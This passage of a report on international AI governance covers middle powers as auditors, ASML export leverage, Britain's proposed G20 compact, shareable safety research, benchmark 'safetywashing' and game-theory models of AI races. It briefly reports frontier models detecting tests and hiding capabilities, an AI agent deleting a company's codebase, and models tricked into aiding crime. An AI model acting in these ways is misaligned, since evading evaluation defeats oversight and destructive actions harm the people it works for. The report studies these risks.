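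Autonomy could also make the world less safe. A third developer as risky as the two in the earlier example would raise the chance of at least one disaster from about 10 percent to about 14 percent. Middle powers that want their own frontier model would therefore add less risk by building one together than by building several. They could set stricter safety standards than existing developers, but they would face the same pressure to catch up quickly.

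### Can middle powers act as brokers?

A state without its own frontier model can still influence states that have one. In *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics argues that middle powers can gain influence because the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's AI systems.

Even someone with full access to a large model's parameters may not be able to work out why it produced a particular answer, and methods for explaining its behaviour can give conflicting results. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their systems secret. Tran expects both problems to last. Regulators therefore rely on procedures they can inspect, such as audits, certificates and records of how a company tested its model.

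Rivals that distrust each other's tests might both accept an audit from a third country that has technical skill and a reputation for honesty and does not depend completely on either of them. That country could then help decide what the audit covers.

The service could be very valuable, because even an imperfect auditor could make possible an agreement that the United States would otherwise refuse. In the earlier example, the United States gained 2 from an agreement to delay risky training if China complied and lost 10 if China cheated. At a 70 percent chance of compliance, the agreement was worth 1.4 − 3 = −1.6 to the United States, so it would refuse. Now suppose an auditor has a chance *q* of catching any cheating early enough to prevent the loss. The agreement is then worth 1.4 − 3(1 − *q*), which is positive once *q* is above about 53 percent.

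Tran supports the theory with three cases. South Korea, which sent more than half of its chip exports to China in 2024, delayed choosing a side and won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying US equipment to their Chinese factories. Singapore worked with different powers on different issues and developed procedures that others could adopt. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to move the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

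The Korean case shows that a middle power can bargain, but South Korea's bargaining power came from memory chips and its alliance with the United States. It would have had that power even if AI systems were easy to inspect. The gains were also fragile, because the waivers depended on the US government, which signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke them. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Biden-era chip rules as a gain, but the Trump administration scrapped those rules.

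India's influence is closer to what the theory predicts. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits India's AI summit that year with putting developing countries' needs at the centre of the agenda, after earlier summits had marginalised many of those countries. India changed what governments discussed, which matters to countries that had been left out, but there is no sign that it changed how American or Chinese companies test their models.

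None of the cases shows a middle power auditing one rival's system and the other rival accepting the result, which would best support the theory. Tran acknowledges that three selected cases are only an initial exploration and does not claim a full causal theory. The evidence so far supports the weaker claim that middle powers can shape procedures and agendas.

An auditor would also need access that only the developer's country can grant. China could let Singapore inspect a commercial model while hiding a military one, and the United States could do the same. An auditor would have the most influence if both rivals needed its help and no other country could provide it, but if several trusted countries offered to do the audits, the rivals could choose whichever asked for least in return.

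### The Netherlands and ASML

The Netherlands has the clearest material advantage of any middle power because it is home to ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines. Chatham House calls this a geopolitical bargaining chip. The Dutch government gained some control over ASML's exports in September 2024, when the company began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences for two older immersion machines. The change brought Dutch rules into line with American ones, so the Netherlands gained more authority over licensing procedure than over export policy.

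In principle, the Dutch government could license new ASML machines only for chipmakers whose customers accept safety tests. It has not done so, and the threat would be clumsy because the same machine prints circuits for phones, cars and AI processors, and chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own. Leicht describes export controls on ASML's machines as a "desperation move" that might not serve Dutch economic interests.

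The United States could also block much of the plan. As Brookings explains, American rules apply to some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, and ASML needs parts from its subsidiary in San Diego. The United States can therefore stop some sales that the Dutch government would allow. It could not force the Netherlands to approve a sale, but it could respond to a refusal with tariffs or limits on AI chips. Brookings advises middle powers not to use their supply positions to apply pressure, for fear of provoking this kind of confrontation.

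### Singapore as a convenor

Singapore has no equivalent of ASML, and Tran attributes its influence to its data centres and undersea cables, and to rules that companies elsewhere find useful. In 2019 Singapore published a framework for governing AI that industry groups have adopted as a template. It also hosted the conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, the scientists' research agenda. Because Singapore works with both Washington and Beijing, experts from each can attend its meetings without appearing to give in to the other.

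Singapore has far more influence over AI standards than its population of about six million would suggest. Developers can adopt a good framework voluntarily, and companies that want to serve Southeast Asia through Singapore have a reason to follow its procedures. But Singapore relies on persuasion, and either great power can stay away from a meeting, ignore the recommendations or refuse access to a model. Much of the computing infrastructure in Singapore also belongs to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are subject to American law.

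Singapore may find it harder to keep its position between the United States and China. It belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that warned signatories they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover independent projects by middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If Washington enforced such a rule, Singapore might keep its access to American technology but lose some of the neutrality that makes it useful to China.

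### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to turn a convening role into an agreement between governments. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

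- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail resembles the role Tran gives to middle powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain will seek this agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking agreement first avoids burdening British companies alone, but it means Britain is asking other countries to accept duties it has not yet written into its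 own law.

So far Britain has gained the year of control over the agenda that every G20 presidency gets, and attention from the heads of leading AI companies, but no agreement. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block a text.

The United States has already made its objection public. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that President Trump told the UN General Assembly the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, hours before Burnham promised the assembly common global standards for it on September 22. Earlier that month, the United States had asked the G20 to build no new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

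The other members then agreed to much of what Washington wanted. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all of them backed principles that favour existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms. Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself without human direction, a harm nobody has yet demonstrated. The Compact could fit those principles if it relied on voluntary standards and existing bodies such as the AI Security Institute, but not if it created a new inspectorate with power over American companies.

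Britain's own dependence makes it harder to press the point. It presented itself as an "honest broker" during a trip in September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the same trip, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes stalled talks over British online safety rules and a 2 percent tax on digital services. The United States has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes, and American companies have abandoned some of the investments promised alongside the deal. Washington could put economic pressure on Britain over the Compact without mentioning AI safety. Beijing may also doubt that such a close American partner can be neutral.

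The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarizing a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown's partners were already losing banks and jobs. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may also need a crisis. If one came, governments could save time by starting from Britain's draft standards, even if the G20 had refused to adopt them in 2027.

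For most developing countries, the Compact would be another text written largely without them. The African Union has a seat in the G20, but few of its members have their own. The four guardrails do not distinguish between a country that builds frontier models and one that imports them. Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise comes closest to differentiated responsibilities, since a country without its own testers could ask Britain for help. That country would still depend on Britain to keep offering help and on developers to let the institute examine their models.

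## Which parts of AI safety rivals can share

Britain's AI Security Institute could give every country a copy of the same test, but it has a limited number of testers to lend. Because only some contributions to AI safety can serve every country at once, it helps to separate the outcome, a low risk of catastrophe, from the research, tests, people and equipment that help produce it.

### The outcome and the means

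A lower risk of any harm that crosses borders is a public good. If the chance of an engineered pandemic falls, for example, every country is safer.

How countries' efforts combine depends on the kind of harm. Safety from accidents is close to a summation good. In the earlier example of two risky developers, one developer's precautions cut the combined chance of a disaster from about 10 percent to about 6 percent. Those precautions would have achieved nothing if safety from accidents were a strict weakest-link good, as the World Internet Conference's comparison with a barrel implies.

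Safety from misuse is closer to a weakest-link good, because attackers can choose their tools. Suppose five equally capable models are available. Four refuse 99 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack, and the fifth refuses half. An attacker will use the fifth, so making the other four stricter adds almost no protection.

The table classifies the means. It simplifies, since most of them come in several forms.

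| Means | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Which contribution matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | No | Only before publication | The best, for a breakthrough; the total, for gradual progress |
| Standards and procedures | No | Not once they are public | The weakest, because a careless developer can ignore them |
| Tests for dangerous behaviour | No at first, but wide use can spoil them | Yes | The best |
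| Incident reports | No | Yes | The total |
| Secure facilities | Yes, when they are full | Yes | The weakest, if several facilities hold the same model |
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes | The total |
| Compute | Yes | Yes | The total |

Of the means covered here, only published findings and standards fully fit the definition of a public good. Unpublished findings, tests and incident reports are club goods while their owners keep them from outsiders. Staff, compute and crowded facilities are private goods, though two states can pool them.

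Tests are an unusual case because they can stop measuring what they did before. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling the answers.

A state may lose by giving a competitor a safety technique that also makes the competitor's models more powerful, even when the technique is non-rival.

### Why safety research can make models more capable

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example of a technique that improves both safety and capability. People pick the better answer in each pair a model produces. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first model to produce answers the second one scores highly.

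Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the answers people prefer. If people prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a burglary, the model learns to refuse. But people also prefer answers that are correct, clear and complete, so the same training makes the model better at following instructions of every kind, including military ones. A state that taught its rival to do RLHF better would be helping it build models that are both safer and more useful.

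In machine unlearning, a developer trains a model to do badly on a narrow subject, such as methods for making pathogens, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. This makes the model slightly less capable, so a rival cannot use the method to get ahead. The list of facts to remove would be more sensitive, because it would show what a weapons programme might want to know. States could share the method and let each country compile its own list.

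Unlearning is easy to share partly because it does not yet work very well. According to the 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus*, the scientists' research agenda, the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only a few hundred steps of further training on harmful data. Filtering the data before training seems to work better. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards left a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models treated after training.

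### Whether safety tests measure safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They suspected that some models did well on safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) simply because they were more capable.

The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

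Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is identical, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They called anything below 0.4 low. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
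|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

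Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. For example, BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has two kinds of question. The first kind gives too little information to answer, so a model may fall back on stereotypes, and scores on these questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability. The second kind contains the answer, so it mainly tests reading, and scores had a correlation of 0.77. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting scores on the second kind as a measure of safety.

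A rival state that had promised to invest in safety could instead pay for a larger model and cite its higher TruthfulQA score as evidence that it had kept its promise.

The study does not show that work on truthfulness always makes models more capable. It compared different models, so a technique applied to a single model could still make that model more truthful without making it better at writing code. The models are also old now, and later studies suggest the relationship is more complicated.

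Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Models' scores across all the records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the correlation was 0.16 for scores on the safe records alone. Under the benchmark's usual scoring rule, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

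A correlation that Wang and colleagues found in a small sample disappeared when they added more models. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures from Ren's 26 models, though less so about the broad difference between 0.8 and −0.8.

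Safety is probably several qualities rather than one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. One was strictness, as models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models similarly, while those for the same safety concept did not. It notes that the safety benchmarks are not necessarily bad, since a concept such as fairness may have several sides.

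An agreement that required every model to reach a certain safety score would mean little, because each country could choose a test that its own models pass. Negotiators would have to specify the test, the scoring rule and the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

### Where cooperation is least risky

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on safety. Joint research might advance the most powerful AI systems, which a state may want to avoid or to do alone. It might help the rival more than the state that is ahead. It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, a study of AI-enabled cyberattacks could reveal the weak points of a power grid. Finally, a hostile partner might use the project to do damage, for instance by hiding a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in shared software.

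They then rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI worldwide | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
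| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is relatively safe for rivals to work on together because it usually means checking a claim that someone has already made. A state could prove how much compute it used to train a model without revealing how to train a better one. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how its security works, and a partner who helps design a checking device could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs of such devices and paying outsiders to find flaws.

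Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They are the safest area for rivals to cooperate on because they mostly record what both sides already know. For the same reason, they can bring careless developers up to the level of careful ones but cannot solve unsolved problems.

Countries may also use standards for commercial advantage. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say Chinese actors have promoted standards at the International Telecommunication Union, then used these rules to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China. The researchers regard such cases as exceptions.

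The ratings for infrastructure and evaluations each cover projects with very different risks. A partner could use a shared computing centre to train a dangerous model as easily as to run a safety experiment, though the other partners would be more likely to notice than if the centre were not shared. Software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, carries much less risk. Among evaluations, joint testing for biased answers reveals little, but joint testing of a model's knowledge of biological weapons draws on expertise that governments keep secret.

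These ratings are the judgements of 22 researchers who all list Western affiliations, so officials in Beijing might see the dangers differently. The researchers also did not set out to compare benefits. Agreeing on a common definition of an incident may be the safest work for rivals to share, but it may prevent fewer disasters than a riskier joint test.

American and Chinese scientists have collaborated on AI safety without waiting for their governments. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most such papers have no foreign co-author.

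### Precedents from nuclear weapons and fusion

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for *permissive action links*, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Machine unlearning meets both conditions fairly well. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) meets only the first, because it also makes a model more useful, whereas permissive action links don't make a weapon more powerful.

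The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military activity. The treaty fixed camera resolution in advance, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft or supply its own, so each side knew how much the other could learn. As relations between the treaty's main members declined, the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

Rivals have also shared costs through ITER, a fusion project whose members include China, Russia and the United States. Ho and colleagues used ITER as a model for a joint AI laboratory, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule. A delay of that length would matter more in AI, where a safety method can become outdated within a year or two.

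Governments owned nuclear weapons and the devices that made them safer, so they could decide to share those devices. Private companies, however, own most frontier AI models and know the most about their faults, so a government that wanted to share this knowledge would first have to obtain it.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) reaches conclusions similar to those of Bucknall and colleagues, but it is not independent support for them. It cites their study for the idea of "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors would gain by sharing, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers.

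The two editions differ as follows:

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting in Singapore | 26 April 2025 | 18 and 19 May 2026 |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Main areas of research | Assessing risk, developing safe systems, controlling them in use | The same three, plus society's resilience to failures and misuse |
| Examples of shared interests | Thresholds for unacceptable risk, warnings about newly found dangers, incident data, lessons about managing risk | Risk thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities, filters for harmful training data, hardware that can prove compliance, the risks of open-weight models, incident reports, standards for AI agents |

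More than 100 people attended each meeting. The first included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The second also included people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. This was an advance because safety methods will have no effect in China unless Chinese companies adopt them. However, participants in 2025 spoke for themselves, not their employers, and no US federal agency appears in either edition's list of contributors.

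The second edition added resilience because cases of misuse had multiplied and prevention was not enough. Some resilience work should be easy for rivals to share. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. Better checks don't improve anyone's AI models. They are also a weakest-link good, because a customer turned away by one laboratory can try another. The United States and China would therefore each gain from careful checks in the other country.

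The editions also differ on tests for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 edition warned that ways of bringing out more dangerous abilities in a model could be sensitive to share. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition calls better tests a shared interest and omits the warning, although a large part of such testing is finding a model's most dangerous abilities.

#### The comparison with aviation

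Both editions compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. The comparison works well for accidents. If a sensor fails on one company's aircraft, a report can help the other prevent a crash without showing it how to build a more efficient wing. Both companies also benefit when passengers trust flying.

AI developers could exchange incident reports. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. A report explaining how this happened could help other developers make their agents ask for permission before deleting files, and it would reveal almost nothing about how to build a more capable agent.

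The comparison works less well for misuse. Until developers fix the fault, a report that describes how criminals tricked a model into helping them can teach other criminals to do the same. It may also reveal what the model can do. If an American company reported that its model had broken into a well-defended network, Chinese officials would learn about a possible weapon as well as a safety problem.

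Aircraft accidents are also hard to hide, because a crash leaves wreckage and public authorities investigate it. When a model misbehaves inside the company that built it, people outside may never find out. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it will therefore carry only what each side discovers and decides to report.

### What a rival learns from a shared test

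Suppose an American institute has a test of whether a model can break into computer networks. The test has 100 tasks and an *elicitation method*, a set of instructions and tools for getting the best performance out of a model. The institute considers a model dangerous if it can solve 40 tasks. A Chinese developer's model solves 20 when given only the tasks, and 45 with the elicitation method.

Elicitation can make a large difference to how well a model performs. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, telling models to "think step by step" significantly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products.

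| What the institute shares | What the developer learns about its model | What else the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| The subject and the threshold | Nothing until it writes its own test | Knowledge of what the United States considers dangerous |
| The tasks | It solves 20, so it appears safe | A target for training, and any secrets the tasks contain |
| The tasks and the elicitation method | It solves 45, so it is dangerous | A way to make its model solve 45 |
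| Only the result of a sealed test | It is above the threshold | Knowledge that some method can get it there |

Sharing the test's tasks without the elicitation method could be worse than sharing nothing, because the developer would see a score of 20 and might release a model that a skilled attacker could push to 45. To give the developer an accurate test, the institute would have to share the method too, but the method also makes the model better at breaking into networks.

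A sealed test avoids much of this problem. The developer loads its model into a secure computer that neither side can look inside, and the institute loads the tasks and the elicitation method. The computer reports only whether the model reached the threshold. *The Singapore Consensus* calls the ideal "double-blindness", meaning that the tester cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the test. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that a secure environment can keep test data private.

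The two sides would have to agree on the threshold in advance, as the Open Skies Treaty fixed the resolution of its cameras. If the institute could change the threshold and repeat the test, it could find the model's exact score. For whole-number scores from 0 to 100, seven answers would be enough, because each can rule out about half of the remaining scores. The two sides would also need to limit how many versions of a model the developer could submit. Otherwise the developer could keep making small changes until one version passed, perhaps without making the model any safer.

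A sealed test would be useless if the model detected the test and hid what it could do. The 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* reports that some frontier models can already detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The developer could also submit a weaker model than the one it uses. It would have to prove to the institute that the two were the same, without handing over the model.

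## Whether self-interested rivals would hold back

If a shared test shows that a country's newest AI is dangerous, its government still has to decide whether to delay it. When a rival is close behind, a delay could let the rival take the lead. Researchers have used game theory to study this choice since 2013. Much of their work concerns *superintelligence*, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically important work, because the first state to build it might gain a lasting advantage over every other.

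### Why competitors cut safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

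A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with enmity 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team could overtake it by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.7. The second team would then have almost a 70 percent chance of a payoff of 1, instead of a certain payoff of 0. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could not pass it even by dropping every precaution. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity were 0.5, the leader would only have to go down to 0.6. The leader's safety level rises in proportion to its lead, so a narrow lead helps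 very little.

Knowing a rival's progress can therefore be dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The maximum capability is 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
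| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability expect a large difference in capability to decide the race, so neither expects to gain enough by cutting safety. If they find out that they are almost level, the one in front has to cut safety. More knowledge sometimes lowers the risk, however. With a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5, two teams face a 56 percent risk if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if they know both. In every case, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

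The last row is also relevant to middle powers that want their own frontier models. Even when nobody knows who is ahead, increasing the number of hostile teams from two to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent.

This game does not show that the United States and China should stop watching each other, because its teams choose only once and cannot respond if they see a rival cutting safety or adding to it. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong and colleagues also set every team's payoff from a disaster at 0. A team that loses to a rival it hates (enmity 1) gets 0 too, so a team that expects such a loss has nothing more to fear from a disaster.

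### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who favour racing usually treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call this a central tenet of the case for racing and reject it. They argue that racing is not in a state's interest, partly because a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

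Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence fails on its own premises. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a rival that saw the United States approaching superintelligence would have reason to attack American data centres before it was built. An AI strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. If control held, the few people who had it could overpower their own country's institutions, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

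If states take these dangers seriously, each prefers joint restraint to being the only one to race, and the contest becomes an assurance game. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, a state's expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

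In the earlier example of an agreement to delay risky training, the United States needed 83 percent confidence because being cheated was by far its worst outcome. In Katzke and Futerman's account, being cheated is only slightly worse than both states racing, so a state risks little by trusting its rival. Even quite poor verification can then be enough.

They accept that fear alone could start a race. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control of its own. So the United States builds one, although it would have preferred that nobody did.

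A government that expects a decisive advantage but trusts its engineers to keep control may still see a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman answer that only a very sudden leap in capability would give a decisive advantage, and that engineers are most likely to lose control during such a leap. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about a technology that nobody has built, and it will not persuade a government that is confident in its own laboratories.

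Company leaders have at least described their position as an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that at Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. A company that privately meant to race could make the same statements, since it would lose little by doing so.

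### Four possible outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe be worse than losing and worked out when each kind of game arises. Two states each choose to race or to pause, where pausing means taking every precaution before going further. Four quantities decide what they do:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
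- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The catastrophe cost, *C*, is how bad a loss of control would be for both states, compared with a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far the result depends on something other than capability and speed.

An outcome is *stable* if neither state would gain by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues found four patterns.

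| Pattern | Stable outcome | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe more than they want to win |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each will pause if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful leader |

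Trust is the assurance game that Katzke and Futerman described, and preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. So those who see an assurance game and those who see a prisoner's dilemma may be describing the same contest with different values of *C*.

#### An illustration with two equal states

The following example simplifies the game, using illustrative numbers close to those from Roussel and colleagues' formulas when *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, and one that wins after pausing never does. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time.

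A state that races alone therefore wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The table shows a state's expected payoff from its own choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.12*C* |
| **Race** | 0.68 − 0.12*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, a state does better by racing when 0.68 − 0.12*C* is more than 0.5, that is, when *C* is below 1.5. If the rival races, racing is better when *C* is below 7.5. So each state races whatever the other does when *C* is below 1.5, and pauses whatever the other does when *C* is above 7.5. Between those values, each does best by copying its rival.

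At *C* = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 0.5 if both pause but 0.56 if it races alone, so both race and get 0.275. At *C* = 4 a lone racer gets only 0.2, so neither state wants to break a joint pause. But if both are already racing, neither wants to stop alone, because its expected payoff would fall from −0.175 to −0.28.

Within the middle range, the trust needed for a joint pause falls sharply as *C* rises. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 73 percent sure that its rival will. At *C* = 4 it needs to be 26 percent sure, and at *C* = 7 about 2 percent. Inspections would therefore help most when *C* is only a little above 1.5. At higher values, each side could mostly rely on the other's fear of a catastrophe.

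A smaller gap between winning and losing also encourages rivals to hold back. If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, perhaps because it can buy the winner's medicines and software, the two thresholds fall from 1.5 and 7.5 to about 0.75 and 5.

Greater uncertainty has a similar effect in the full game, because a racing state is less sure of getting ahead. For equal states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9 when σ is 0.1, and 0.8 and 2.2 when it is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ is closer to a measure of how much luck affects the race.

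### A leader and a laggard

The United States has far more compute than China, so an example with unequal states may be more realistic. Suppose the leader wins 80 percent of the time if both states make the same choice, 95 percent if only the leader races, and 50 percent if only the laggard races. Everything else stays as before.

The laggard has much more to gain from racing, while the leader would race mainly out of fear that the laggard will. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent. If the laggard pauses, racing raises the leader's chance only from 80 to 95 percent, and the added risk of catastrophe outweighs that gain unless *C* is below about 0.05.

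| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Equal states | Leader and laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.5 to 2.4 | Both race or both pause | Both race |
| 2.4 to 3 | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races |
| 3 to 7.5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 7.5 | Both pause | Both pause |

Inequality makes a pause harder to reach when *C* is between 1.5 and 3, and easier to keep when it is between 3 and 7.5. Above 2.4, the leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races. Above 3, the laggard knows this and prefers to pause too, so the two don't need to trust each other. This supports part of the case for provision by the leader, since a state that is well ahead can accept the risk of pausing first. But below 3, the leader's restraint may be useless, because the laggard will race while the leader pauses.

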